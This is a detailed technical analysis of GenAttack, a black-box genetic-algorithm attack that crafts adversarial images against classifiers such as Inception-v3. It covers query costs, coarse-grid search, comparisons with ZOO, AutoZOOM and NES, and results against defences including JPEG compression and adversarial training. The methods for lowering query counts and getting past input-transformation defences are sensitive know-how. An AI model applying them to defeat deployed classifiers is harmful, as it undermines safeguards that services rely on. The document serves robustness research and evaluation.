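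MindSpore's later documentation adds an untargeted mode, attacks on object detectors, and a penalty on perturbation size with a default weight of 0.1. It also wrongly describes a higher temperature as increasing the differences between selection probabilities. A higher temperature reduces those differences, which weakens selection.

Another library, Foolbox, has its own version, described in *Decision-based attacks*. "Decision-based" usually refers to attacks that need only the predicted label, although GenAttack needs scores. By default, Foolbox uses a population of 10 for 10 generations, or about 100 queries per run. It can also repeat the search with different L∞ limits to look for the smallest perturbation that works, using 20 steps by default. In the paper, the limit stays fixed and the attack may use up to 10,000 times as many queries as one of these runs.

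Results labelled "GenAttack" may therefore come from algorithms that differ in how they select parents, how long they search and whether they keep images within the L∞ limit. A success rate could be low because of a library's 100-query default, or high because it includes images outside the limit. To compare such a result with the original paper's, a reader needs to know which program the researchers ran and with what settings.

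## Keeping the query count down on large images

### What a generation costs

The attacker queries each elite only once, so G generations with a population of N cost this many queries:

N + (G − 1)(N − 1) = G(N − 1) + 1.

With N = 6, the attack makes five queries per generation, plus one extra query over the whole run. Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 11,081 queries for targeted attacks on Inception-v3, or 2,216 generations.

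The published code counts queries with this formula, but it runs the classifier on all six candidates in every generation, including the elite. An attack that it counts as 11,081 queries therefore takes 13,296 evaluations. To make only 11,081, an attacker would have to store the elite's score. The code's step limit counts generations rather than queries, so the 500,000 steps in the recommended command for the GA baseline allow about 2.5 million queries.

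### Population size and mutation rate

With a larger population, GenAttack tries more candidates in each generation, but each one requires a query. Alzantot and colleagues tried different population sizes on 20 images and chose six as a compromise between the number of generations and the number of queries.

The linear model of mutation gives a rough idea of this trade-off, if every child starts as a copy of the elite. The table shows the average improvement in the best score, measured in standard deviations of a mutation's effect:

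| Population size | New queries per generation | Gain per generation | Gain per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 19 | 1.84 | 0.10 |

In this model the best population is two, the elite and a single child, which needs about 40% fewer queries than a population of six. Larger populations only reduce the number of generations, which matters if the service can score several images at once. The model leaves out any benefit from crossing different candidates, so we can't conclude from it that six is the wrong choice. But 20 images is a small sample, and Alzantot's commands for MNIST and CIFAR-10 use a population of four.

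Alzantot and colleagues also studied the mutation rate, ρ. A low rate slows progress, while a high rate disturbs many values that were already helpful. For ImageNet, they chose a rate that starts high and falls during the attack.

### Searching on a coarser grid

A population of six is very small for searching 268,203 values. For ImageNet, GenAttack therefore applies crossover and mutation to noise on a smaller grid, an idea from AutoZOOM. The grid has 96 by 96 points with three colours, or 27,648 values, about a tenth of the full number. To score a candidate, the attacker enlarges the noise to 299 by 299 pixels, adds it to the original image and submits the result to the classifier.

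GenAttack enlarges the noise grid by bilinear resizing. Each pixel's noise is a weighted average of the four nearest grid values, with closer values getting more weight. Neighbouring grid points are about 3.1 pixels apart, so the noise changes gradually between them.

The published code clips the noise only after enlarging it, which can make the result much less smooth. Take a row of four pixels between two neighbouring grid points, with δmax at 0.05:

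| Stored grid values | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 and −0.05 | +0.050 | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.046 |
| +0.20 and −0.20, before clipping | +0.200 | +0.072 | −0.057 | −0.185 |
| +0.20 and −0.20, after clipping | +0.050 | +0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

Where neighbouring grid values differ in sign, bilinear averaging produces a gentle slope between them, which keeps some pixels well below the L∞ limit. If the stored values are well past the limit, clipping turns this slope into two flat patches with a sharp edge between them, so the attack can use almost the full L∞ limit at every pixel.

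Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) misdescribe this scheme in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*. They write that GenAttack uses a variation of random grouping, where one number controls a set of pixels scattered over the image. That would produce rough noise, whereas bilinear resizing produces smooth noise. The mistake shouldn't affect their measurements of GenAttack, since they ran the official code with the recommended settings. For their own attack they chose square blocks of pixels, after also testing linear interpolation and random grouping in preliminary experiments.

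### Why smooth noise can fool a classifier

Searching fewer values helps only if changing them still moves the classifier's output. In a linear model, this depends on whether neighbouring pixels have similar weights. For example, assume all the weights have the same size and the noise must be constant over blocks of nine pixels. If the weights in each block also share a sign, random block noise typically moves the output three times as far as random noise on separate pixels, and the largest possible shift is the same for both. If the signs are random, block noise moves the output no further than pixel noise does, and its largest possible shift is only 27% of that for pixel noise. Smooth noise therefore relies on the classifier responding to neighbouring pixels in similar ways.

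Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) give a reason to expect this in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*. Most of the content of a natural image is in its low frequencies, the patterns that change slowly across the picture. JPEG compression relies on this. A network trained on such images probably learns to respond to the same patterns.

They tested the idea by adding random noise of a fixed total size to 1,000 ImageNet images and counting how often ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, changed its label. The label changed most often with noise built only from the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves a sixty-fourth of the original number of values, and least often with unrestricted noise. The test involved no search, so an easier search can't explain the improvement.

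In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), *GenAttack* co-author Yash Sharma, with Ding and Brubaker, separated the two explanations in a different way. They limited perturbations to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies and compared attacks with the same number of free values. Low frequencies always gave the highest success rate. Shrinking and re-enlarging the perturbation with bilinear interpolation, much as GenAttack does, gave similar results. They concluded that low frequencies themselves help, apart from any benefit of a smaller search space. But their attacks used gradients from a known network, so the experiments don't measure how many queries a black-box attacker would save.

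### What the restriction gives up

An attack on a coarse grid can't use fine patterns, even when these would fool the classifier with a smaller change. Guo and colleagues measured the loss by giving an attacker full access to the network's gradients and restricting only the frequencies of the perturbation:

| Values available | Share of the full image | Success rate | Mean squared change per pixel value |
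|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 2,352 | 1.6% | 100% | 0.000069 |
| 588 | 0.4% | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 147 | 0.1% | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

With 1.6% of the values, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared change was 2.5 times as large. GenAttack keeps about 10% of the values, so its restriction is much milder. But these attacks could enlarge the perturbation when necessary. GenAttack has a fixed L∞ limit, so an image that requires a larger smooth perturbation would count as a failure.

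Black-box attacks show the same trade-off. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes untargeted attacks on MNIST with 9 to 784 free values. Attacks with fewer free values generally succeeded more often than those with all 784, but success dropped again at 9, perhaps because a perturbation with so few free values can seldom fool the classifier.

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, used square tiles of constant noise. They compared 30 and 50 tiles, apparently counted along each side of the image, in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with GenAttack's L∞ limit of 0.05. With CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which changes work well together, the coarser 30-tile setting lowered the average from 630 queries to 589 and the success rate from 99.2% to 98.9%. With a simpler strategy that keeps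 one candidate, the average fell from 510 to 466 and the success rate from 97.3% to 95.2%. A version that searched only among changes of plus or minus δmax did slightly better on both measures with 30 tiles.

Meunier and colleagues also found that a single random tiled pattern, without any search, often changed the label. The same tile count worked best for all three networks and all the noise levels they tried. The success of random patterns may not carry over to targeted attacks, because a random pattern that weakens the original label has little chance of producing one particular label out of a thousand.

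A coarse perturbation can also consist of one small pattern repeated across the image, as in *You Only Query Once* (2021). A smaller pattern is easier to search for, but repeating it makes the perturbation less flexible and may lower the success rate. GenAttack's grid allows the noise to vary across the image.

### Mutations that shrink during the attack

GenAttack's second addition for large images reduces the mutation rate ρ and the mutation range α when progress stalls. Large mutations can bring quick gains at first, but later they are more likely to spoil a good candidate than to improve it. Alzantot and colleagues use the rules

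ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ)

where k is the number of plateaus so far. A plateau is a run of 100 generations without improvement. Each one reduces both settings by 10% until they reach their minimums, which happens at k = 10 for α and k = 16 for ρ.

With a population of six, 100 generations cost 500 queries, so ρ can't reach its minimum before about 8,000 queries. It can take much longer in the published code, which waits 300 generations when the target's probability is at least 0.40 below that of the top label. The table shows the fewest queries needed to reach each stage:

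| Plateaus (k) | ρ | α | Grid values altered per child | Queries with 100-generation plateaus | Queries with 300-generation plateaus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 13,824 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 8,163 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 4,820 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2,765 | 8,000 | 24,000 |

An attack of median length can fit only seven of the longer plateaus. If all its plateaus were that long, ρ would end at about 0.24 and α at about 0.19. Many attacks may therefore succeed before the settings reach their minimums.

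The code also mutates every grid value in each of the first ten generations, whatever ρ is. It uses an α of 0.4 for this, so each mutation can change a value by up to 0.02 when δmax is 0.05. This quickly fills the grid with noise, because at the start only about 10% of the values differ from zero.

The code measures progress by the smallest gap any candidate has achieved between the target's probability and the top label's, rather than by the fitness function. Suppose the target's probability doubles from 0.0003 to 0.0006 while the top label's rises from 0.900 to 0.905. The fitness improves by about 0.69, but the gap widens, so the code counts the generation as one without progress. Early in an attack, the schedule could therefore shrink the mutations even though the fitness is still rising.

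GenAttack only lowers its mutation settings and never raises them. The one-candidate strategy that Meunier and colleagues tested adjusts its step size in both directions, doubling it after each success and cutting it by about 16% after each failure. Four failures cancel one success, so the step size settles where about one attempt in five succeeds. GenAttack reacts much more slowly, reducing its mutations by 10% only after about 500 children in a row bring no improvement.

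### How much the additions save

Together, the coarse grid and the shrinking mutations reduced the median query count on Inception-v3 from 97,493 for the GA baseline to 11,081, a factor of 8.8. At Clarifai's price, this cuts the cost per image from about $234 to $27. In an example Alzantot provides with the code, the attack makes Inception-v3 label a squirrel as a parking meter. It took 74,171 queries without the additions and 11,696 with them, a factor of 6.3.

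Alzantot and colleagues don't report the effect of each addition alone. The commands for the squirrel example also differ in a third way. The GA baseline uses a fixed mutation rate ρ of 0.005, while ρ in the full version never falls below 0.1, which is 20 times higher. A higher fixed rate might therefore achieve some of the saving in queries without a schedule.

Under the linear model, the saving might be split between the coarse grid and the higher mutation rate as follows. For a given ρ and α, the share of the largest possible shift gained in each generation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values. The coarse grid has 9.7 times fewer values, so it should make the search about 3.1 times faster, provided it doesn't reduce the largest possible shift. Raising ρ from 0.005 to 0.1 should multiply the speed by a further 4.5, for a total of about 14. The measured factor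 is smaller. The model probably overestimates the benefit of a higher mutation rate, because it has no penalty for changing too many values at once.

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of a smaller search space on another attack, NES, which estimates gradients by querying noisy copies of the image. They changed only the noise, removing the upper half of the frequencies in each direction, which left a quarter of the values. They attacked ResNet-50 with random target labels, an L∞ limit of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries. The median query count for successful attacks fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. The median fell by a factor of 1.8, close to the factor of 2 that a square-root rule predicts for a fourfold reduction in the search space.

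Tu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they ran AutoZOOM with and without dimension reduction. On ImageNet, the reduced attack searched only 1.15% as many values and needed at least 95% fewer queries. Without the reduction, the attack couldn't succeed within 200,000 queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the reduced attack needed only 35% to 40% fewer queries, which may help explain why Alzantot's commands for those datasets don't use a coarse grid.

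That test enlarged the noise with an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild images from compressed versions. Bilinear resizing did nearly as well in AutoZOOM's main ImageNet experiment, needing an average of 14,229 queries against the autoencoder's 13,525, so the large saving probably doesn't depend on a trained network.

Tu and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect a large effect. For gradient descent with estimated gradients, the bound on the remaining error after T steps is proportional to √(d/T), where d is the number of values. With a tenth of the values, a tenth of the steps therefore gives the same bound. If the number of steps GenAttack needs also grew in proportion to d, the coarse grid alone could explain the whole saving. Under the square-root rule, the grid would explain a factor of about 3.1, and the changes to mutation would explain the remaining factor of 2.8.

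Neither rule comes from experiments on genetic algorithms. The published code has separate switches for the grid and the decay schedule, so researchers could measure what each contributes by running the attack with only that one on.

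## Measured query cost and success on undefended classifiers

### The test design

Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack on the networks that Chen and colleagues had used to test ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. The MNIST network labels 99.5% of test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network labels 80% correctly. For ImageNet, they attacked Inception-v3, which ranks the right label first for 78.8% of images.

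The evaluation used 1,000 MNIST images, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, drawn at random from those the networks classified correctly. Each image was assigned a random target label. The L∞ limit δmax was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for the other two datasets. GenAttack could use up to 100,000 queries per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 1,000,000 on ImageNet. The median query counts include only successful attacks.

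| Dataset | GenAttack success | GenAttack median queries | ZOO success | ZOO median queries | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 | 2,127 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 2,568 |
| ImageNet | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 | 236 |

The paper's headline ratios are 2,126, 2,568 and 237, which match the table apart from rounding and a small discrepancy in the last. On ImageNet, the first version of the paper tested only the GA baseline, for which the ratio was about 27.

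The 35 failures on CIFAR-10 don't affect the median query count, but if each ran to the limit, together they used 3.5 million queries. The 965 successes would have used about 0.8 million if their average was close to their median. An attacker could avoid most of these queries by giving up much earlier, but would lose a few slow successes. The CIFAR-10 command in *adversarial genattack*, a copy of the official code, stops earlier, after 10,000 generations of four candidates, or about 30,000 queries.

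The two small-dataset medians also don't fit the counting rule in the published code, which counts the elite only once. That rule allows totals of 801 or 806 for a population of six, and 802 or 805 for a population of four, but not 804 for either. But 804 is 134 generations of six or 201 generations of four, and 996 is also divisible by both six and four. These experiments probably counted the elite again in every generation. If so, an attacker who stored its score would need about a sixth fewer queries with six candidates, or a quarter fewer with four.

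ZOO's success rates on the small datasets were slightly higher in other tests. Chen and colleagues reported 98.9% on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, from 900 targeted attacks on each. Tu and colleagues, who ran ZOO as a baseline for AutoZOOM, got 99.4% and 97.0% from 450 attacks on each. GenAttack's 96.5% on CIFAR-10 is therefore about the same as ZOO's rate, and its only advantage on that dataset is that it uses fewer queries.

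### What ZOO's query counts include

GenAttack stops as soon as the target label ranks first. ZOO has a different goal, which is to find a successful perturbation with the smallest possible L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). It minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · L(x′)

where L is the loss that falls as the target label gains, and c sets how much fooling the classifier matters compared with staying close to the original. Once the target label ranks first, L reaches zero and ZOO goes on shrinking the perturbation. On the small datasets it also repeats the whole optimisation with up to nine values of c, looking for the one that gives the smallest distance.

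This makes a complete run expensive. Each iteration estimates 128 components of the gradient and costs 256 queries. With nine values of c and 1,000 iterations for each, the settings Chen and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a full run takes

9 × 1,000 × 256 = 2,304,000 queries.

ZOO's median of 2,064,798 queries on CIFAR-10 in the GenAttack comparison is 90% of the 2,304,000 that nine complete searches take. Alzantot and colleagues configured ZOO to match the original ZOO experiments, which searched over nine values of c, as do the example commands in *ZOO Attack*, the page for the published code. The GenAttack paper doesn't specify whether ZOO's counts end at the first success, but on CIFAR-10 they almost certainly don't. Eight complete searches take 2,048,000 queries, so if the median counted only queries up to the first success, at least half of the successful attacks would have failed with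 eight values of c and then succeeded with the ninth. An attack that came so close to failing that often would be unlikely to succeed on 93.3% of images.

The AutoZOOM experiments provide direct evidence. Tu and colleagues recorded when ZOO first succeeded against the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They gave it 1,000 iterations in total, or 256,000 queries, and it still succeeded in at least 97% of attacks. The average number of queries depended on the starting value of c, for which they tried 0.1, 1 and 10. They used only 10 for ImageNet. The table compares their averages with GenAttack's medians:

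| Dataset | ZOO, mean queries to first success | Ratio to GenAttack's median | Headline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13,325 to 35,738 | 13 to 36 | 2,126 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,015 to 25,538 | 12 to 32 | 2,568 |
| ImageNet | 2,226,405 | 201 | 237 |

On the small datasets, GenAttack needs fewer queries than ZOO by a factor of tens rather than the claimed thousands.

The corrected ratios are rough. Mean query counts are usually higher than medians because a few hard images need very many queries, so comparing medians would probably shrink the ratios further. On the other hand, the ZOO baseline in these tests searched a coarser perturbation, with 196 values instead of 784 for MNIST and 192 instead of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The original ZOO attack searches the full 784 or 3,072 values and might need more queries to succeed.

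The original search over c could also delay the first success. It starts at 0.01, which may be too small to fool the classifier. Tu and colleagues started higher and multiplied c by ten after every 100 iterations without success. This possible delay leaves more doubt about MNIST than about CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues allowed 3,000 iterations for each value of c on MNIST, so two full-length failed searches would already use 1.5 million queries. The first success could therefore come near two million queries, although ZOO ends a search early if the loss stops falling for 100 iterations. Even with a first success that late, ZOO would have used most of the queries on unsuitable values of c, which a better starting value would avoid.

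ZOO also seems able to find a small perturbation with far fewer than two million queries. In the AutoZOOM tests on MNIST, 96% to 97% of ZOO's successful attacks brought the distortion below a fixed threshold, taking an average of 31,322 to 47,343 queries to do so.

### Why the ImageNet ratio holds up better

Chen and colleagues carried out one targeted ImageNet attack with ZOO, making Inception-v3 label a bagel as a grand piano. They fixed c at 10 because searching over several values would have taken too much computation. Without repeated searches, the query counts for the first success and the full run are much closer together. ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and used another 1.2 million to reduce the distortion before it stopped at iteration 20,000.

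ZOO's median query count in the GenAttack comparison, 2,611,456, equals exactly 10,201 iterations. That many iterations would take about 2.2 hours at the speed of the bagel attack, which ran on the same model of graphics card. Alzantot and colleagues report an average of 2.25 hours for ZOO's successful attacks, so these attacks seem to have ended about halfway through the 20,000 iterations used in the original experiment. Whether they stopped at the first success or somewhat later, the median is close to the 2.2 million queries that ZOO needed in the AutoZOOM tests.

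The success rates are much harder to reconcile. ZOO succeeded on 18 of 100 images in the GenAttack comparison and on 38 of 50 in the AutoZOOM tests, a difference too large to be chance. One likely cause is the constant c. In the AutoZOOM tests, Tu and colleagues multiplied it by ten after every 1,000 iterations without success, while the original ImageNet settings keep it fixed. Run length may also have contributed. Tu and colleagues also drew their images and target labels from only ten randomly chosen classes, which could have made the attacks easier or harder. The 18% is therefore the result for one configuration of ZOO, and not necessarily the most it can achieve.

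On ImageNet, the median query counts include only successful attacks, so they compare GenAttack on all 100 images with ZOO on the 18 where it succeeded. Those 18 were probably easier than average, which favours ZOO. ZOO has no median over all 100 images because more than half of its attacks never succeeded. If its failed attacks used as many queries as its typical successful one, ZOO used about 14.5 million queries for each adversarial example it found. The ratio of the medians may therefore understate how many fewer queries GenAttack needed in this test.

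### Running time

GenAttack saves much less time than it saves queries. The first version of the paper gives these average times for successful attacks, with the ImageNet figure for GenAttack coming from the GA baseline:

| Dataset | GenAttack | ZOO | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 seconds | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 seconds | 90 seconds | 22 seconds |
| ImageNet | 31 minutes | 2.25 hours | 90 seconds |

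The white-box attack, Carlini and Wagner's method, succeeded on every image in all three datasets. ZOO approximates this method with estimated gradients.

On CIFAR-10, GenAttack used about 2,600 times fewer queries than ZOO but finished only about 25 times faster. ZOO submits 256 images at once, which uses a graphics card efficiently, so it processed about 23,000 images a second. GenAttack submits a handful at a time and processed a few hundred a second. Alzantot and colleagues point out that an attacker on a real service would have to send queries one at a time, which would make ZOO much slower. The running times matter mainly to someone testing their own network, who pays for computing time but not for queries.

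### Matching the distortion

ZOO has no L∞ limit, so Alzantot and colleagues measured the largest change to any pixel value in each of its successful examples, averaged these, and used the result as GenAttack's δmax. They say this makes the query comparison fair, but only GenAttack has to stay within that limit. Some of ZOO's successful examples exceeded it, unless all had the same largest change. On ImageNet, the average comes from only 18 images.

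Matching the largest change also leaves GenAttack free to change the image much more overall. ZOO minimises L2 distance, so it can make large changes to a few values and leave the rest almost alone. GenAttack can change every value by the full δmax. Since the L2 distance of such a perturbation is δmax√d for an image with d values, its limit allows these distances:

| Dataset | Largest L2 distance within GenAttack's limit | ZOO's average L2 distance in its own paper |
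|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.4 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | 25.9 | 3.43 (the bagel image) |

GenAttack doesn't necessarily use all this room. But on CIFAR-10, the uniform noise that starts the search in the final paper already has a typical L2 distance of 1.6, four times the average for ZOO's finished examples. ZOO was solving a harder problem in terms of L2 distance, which GenAttack doesn't use. A fair test would give both attacks the same L∞ limit and stop each at its first success.

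### AutoZOOM and NES

ZOO was already easy to beat by the time the final version of *GenAttack* appeared. Alzantot and colleagues also compared GenAttack with AutoZOOM and NES, which estimate the gradient from random changes to the whole image. For these comparisons, on Inception-v3, the paper does specify that it counts queries up to the first success. GenAttack needed 11,081 queries, 15% fewer than AutoZOOM (13,099) and 25% fewer than NES (14,737).

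Neither rival figure matches what the attack's own authors published:

| Attack | Queries in the GenAttack paper | Queries in its authors' own tests | Success in those tests | Control on distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 11,081 | 11,081 (median) | 100 of 100 images | L∞ limit of 0.05 |
| AutoZOOM | 13,099 | 14,229 or 13,525 (means) | 50 of 50 images | Minimises L2 distance |
| NES | 14,737 | 11,550 (median) | 992 of 1,000 images | L∞ limit of 0.05 |

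The comparison with NES is the cleanest because the network, the L∞ limit and the cap of a million queries are all the same. The median that Ilyas and colleagues reported for NES is only 4% higher than GenAttack's, so if that median is right, the two attacks need practically the same number of queries on ImageNet. The 14,737 queries listed for NES match neither this median nor the mean of 24,780 that Ilyas and colleagues gave in their earlier paper for the same task, also with 99.2% success. A new run on different images could explain the discrepancy.

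AutoZOOM's two means are for bilinear resizing and the autoencoder. The count in the GenAttack paper is 3% to 8% lower, which is good agreement if that count is also a mean. If it is a median, like the paper's other counts, the agreement is harder to interpret. The choice of average can matter a lot, since the mean in one of the two NES papers is more than twice the median in the other.

The distortions also differ. Tu and colleagues report a "per-pixel L2 distortion" of about 0.00013 at AutoZOOM's first success. This is probably the mean squared change per value, since their attack minimises the squared L2 distance. Their ZOO result on ImageNet supports this reading, because it would then correspond to an L2 distance of 3.4, almost the same as for the bagel image. AutoZOOM's perturbations would have an L2 distance of about 6 and a typical change per pixel value of about 0.011. A GenAttack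 perturbation that changed every value by the limit of 0.05 would have a mean squared change about 20 times as large. But AutoZOOM may change some values by more than 0.05, which GenAttack can't do, so some of each attack's successes would not count under the other's rules.

On the small datasets, the published figures favour AutoZOOM over GenAttack. Against the same networks, with c starting at 10, its mean query counts are:

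| Attack | MNIST queries | MNIST success | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 510 | 100% | 259 | 100% |
| AutoZOOM, bilinear resizing | 612 | 99.9% | 624 | 99.3% |
| GenAttack (medians) | 996 | 100% | 804 | 96.5% |

AutoZOOM's counts are lower even though they are means, which a few hard images can raise. But they are sensitive to the starting value of c, and at 0.1 both versions needed 1,500 to 2,500 queries on average. The autoencoder must also be trained beforehand on similar images, though this takes no queries to the target. Like ZOO, AutoZOOM has no L∞ limit, so some of its quick successes might exceed GenAttack's limit.

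NES needed more queries than GenAttack on CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues reported a mean of 4,910 with the same network and L∞ limit. Even if NES's median was half its mean, it would be about three times GenAttack's median. However, NES succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 images and GenAttack on 96.5%. GenAttack's median may be lower partly because it excludes hard images that NES eventually solved, but 35 failures in 1,000 are too few to change the median much.

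### What 100 images can show

GenAttack succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images, but its true success rate could be below 100%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 96% to 100%, because an attack with a true success rate of 96.4% would still have a 2.5% chance of 100 successes in a row. On MNIST, GenAttack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, which puts the lower bound at about 99.6%.

The sample is also too small to show that GenAttack succeeds more often than NES. An attack with a true success rate of 99.2%, the rate for NES, would succeed on all 100 images in a random sample about 45% of the time. AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50 of its images, but the lower bound on its success rate is still only about 93%. The data do show that GenAttack succeeds more often than ZOO, at least in the configuration tested, because the confidence interval for ZOO's 18% success rate runs from about 11% to 27%.

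Median query counts are less precise than they look. With 100 successes, a 95% interval for the true median runs roughly from the 40th lowest count to the 61st. The paper doesn't give those counts, but if GenAttack's query counts follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed data, and are as skewed as those for NES, the interval around its median of 11,081 runs from about 8,200 to 15,000. That range includes both 13,099 and 14,737. Running all the attacks on the same images and targets would make the comparison more precise, because differences between easy and hard images would largely cancel, but calculating the improvement would require the counts for each image.

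These intervals reflect only chance variation in the choice of images and target labels. All the ImageNet results come from one network, Inception-v3, and each image had only one target label out of the 999 wrong ones. A larger sample from the same network would narrow the intervals but would not show whether another architecture is easier or harder to attack.

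## Results against defended classifiers

Alzantot and colleagues also ran GenAttack against four defences that were prominent in 2018. One changes how the network is trained, and the other three alter the image before the network receives it. They reported success rates for ZOO in three of the six tests:

| Defence | Images | δmax | GenAttack success | Median queries | Median without the defence | ZOO success |
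|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 | 11,081 | 6% |
| Bit-depth reduction | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 | 804 | – |
| Bit-depth reduction | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 | 11,081 | 8% |
| JPEG compression | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 | 804 | – |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 | 11,081 | 0% |
| Total variance minimisation | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 | 804 | – |

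The medians without a defence all come from attacks with a δmax of 0.05, so the last three rows understate how much harder those defences make the attack.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a network's training data. In the ensemble version, the examples come from other, already trained networks, so the new network learns to resist the kind of example an attacker would make using a substitute network. Ensemble adversarial training was the most effective defence against transferred examples in a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference.

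GenAttack doesn't rely on transfer. Against the defended network, it succeeded on 95 of the 100 images it had also attacked on the ordinary Inception-v3, using the same target labels and about twice as many queries. The L∞ limit of 0.05 was within the competition's range of about 0.02 to 0.06. In the first version of the paper, the GA baseline succeeded on 93% of images against this defended network and 88% against a second one, based on Inception-ResNet-v2. The final paper omits the second network.

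The result shows that resistance to transferred examples gives little protection against a direct search. GenAttack may still fail against a defence built to stop direct attacks, such as training a network on adversarial examples made against that same network. ZOO's 6% success rate is weak evidence about the defence, because ZOO had succeeded on only 18 of these images without it.

### Rounding and compression

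Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels to try to remove small perturbations. Alzantot and colleagues write that "3 bits were reduced", which could mean that three bits remain (8 levels) or that five do (32 levels).

Rounding removes less of the attacker's power than one might expect. Suppose the levels are a distance s apart, s is larger than δmax, and the original pixel values are spread evenly between levels. A change of δmax in the useful direction takes a value across a rounding threshold with probability δmax/s. When it does, the network receives a change of s. The average change is therefore

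(δmax/s) × s = δmax,

the same as without rounding. With eight levels and a δmax of 0.05, about 35% of the values can cross a threshold in the useful direction, and each of them then moves by 0.14, nearly three times the L∞ limit. In a linear model the adversarial examples are still there, but the search is less smooth because many mutations have no effect. That fits the ImageNet result of 95% success for 47% more queries. On CIFAR-10 the median rose by a factor of 3.5.

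JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The quality setting, here 75, controls how coarse the rounding is. In photographs, most of the fine patterns have a strength close to zero, which is the middle of a rounding interval, so weak noise in those patterns rounds back to zero. The averaging argument for bit-depth reduction fails here, which may be why the attack needed a larger δmax. With δmax raised to 0.15, or 38 brightness steps, GenAttack still succeeded less often than it did against bit-depth reduction at 0.05. The paper has no JPEG results at 0.05, so the protection at the original limit is unknown.

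Against JPEG compression, GenAttack's coarse grid and shrinking mutations cut the median number of queries from 190,680 for the GA baseline to 23,822, and the success rate was 89% with or without them. The median fell by a factor of 8.0, slightly less than the 8.8 for an undefended network. A larger saving might have been expected against JPEG, because it should remove less of the smooth noise from the coarse grid than of noise on separate pixels. Against bit-depth reduction, the median fell by a factor of 7.2, and success dropped from 100% to 95%.

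### Total variance minimisation

Total variance minimisation drops about half of the pixels at random and rebuilds the image from the rest, by looking for a smooth picture that agrees with the pixels it kept. It makes a new random choice for every query, so the same image gets different scores each time. To rank candidates in spite of this, Alzantot and colleagues used an averaged fitness:

F(x) = E_r [ log f(x, r)_t − log max_{c≠t} f(x, r)_c ]

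Here r stands for the defence's random choices, and E_r is the average over them. GenAttack estimated this average from 32 queries per candidate. Averaging 32 scores reduces the random error by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. The error in the difference between two candidates' averages is then √(2/32), or a quarter, of the spread of a single score. If two candidates are closer than that, their ranking is largely random.

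Because the formula averages logarithms, it favours candidates that do moderately well every time. Suppose one candidate always gives the target label a probability of 0.10, and another gives it 0.30 half the time and 0.01 the other half. The second has a higher average probability (0.155 against 0.10) but a lower average logarithm (−2.90 against −2.30). If the rival labels are equally strong in both cases, the first candidate becomes the elite.

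Averaging doesn't fully prevent an elite from being selected by luck. Among six equally good candidates, the highest average is typically 1.27 standard errors too high. An attacker who stores that score may keep an overrated elite for many generations while better children rank below it. Rescoring the elite every generation avoids this but takes another 32 queries each time. The paper doesn't specify which method the experiment used.

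The median attack scored 5,888 candidates at 32 queries each, or 188,416 queries, which is above the paper's limit of 100,000 for CIFAR-10. The limit most likely applied to candidates, which would allow up to 3.2 million queries. A limit of 100,000 queries would have allowed only 3,125 candidates per attack, fewer than the median. At Clarifai's price, the median attack would cost about $450 per image, compared with about $2 for the undefended network.

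An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave the target label three times in a row. An image that gets the target label only half the time passes this test one time in eight, so it would soon pass by chance if the program repeated the test in every generation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied a stricter test to another randomised defence, requiring the classifier to be wrong ten times out of ten.

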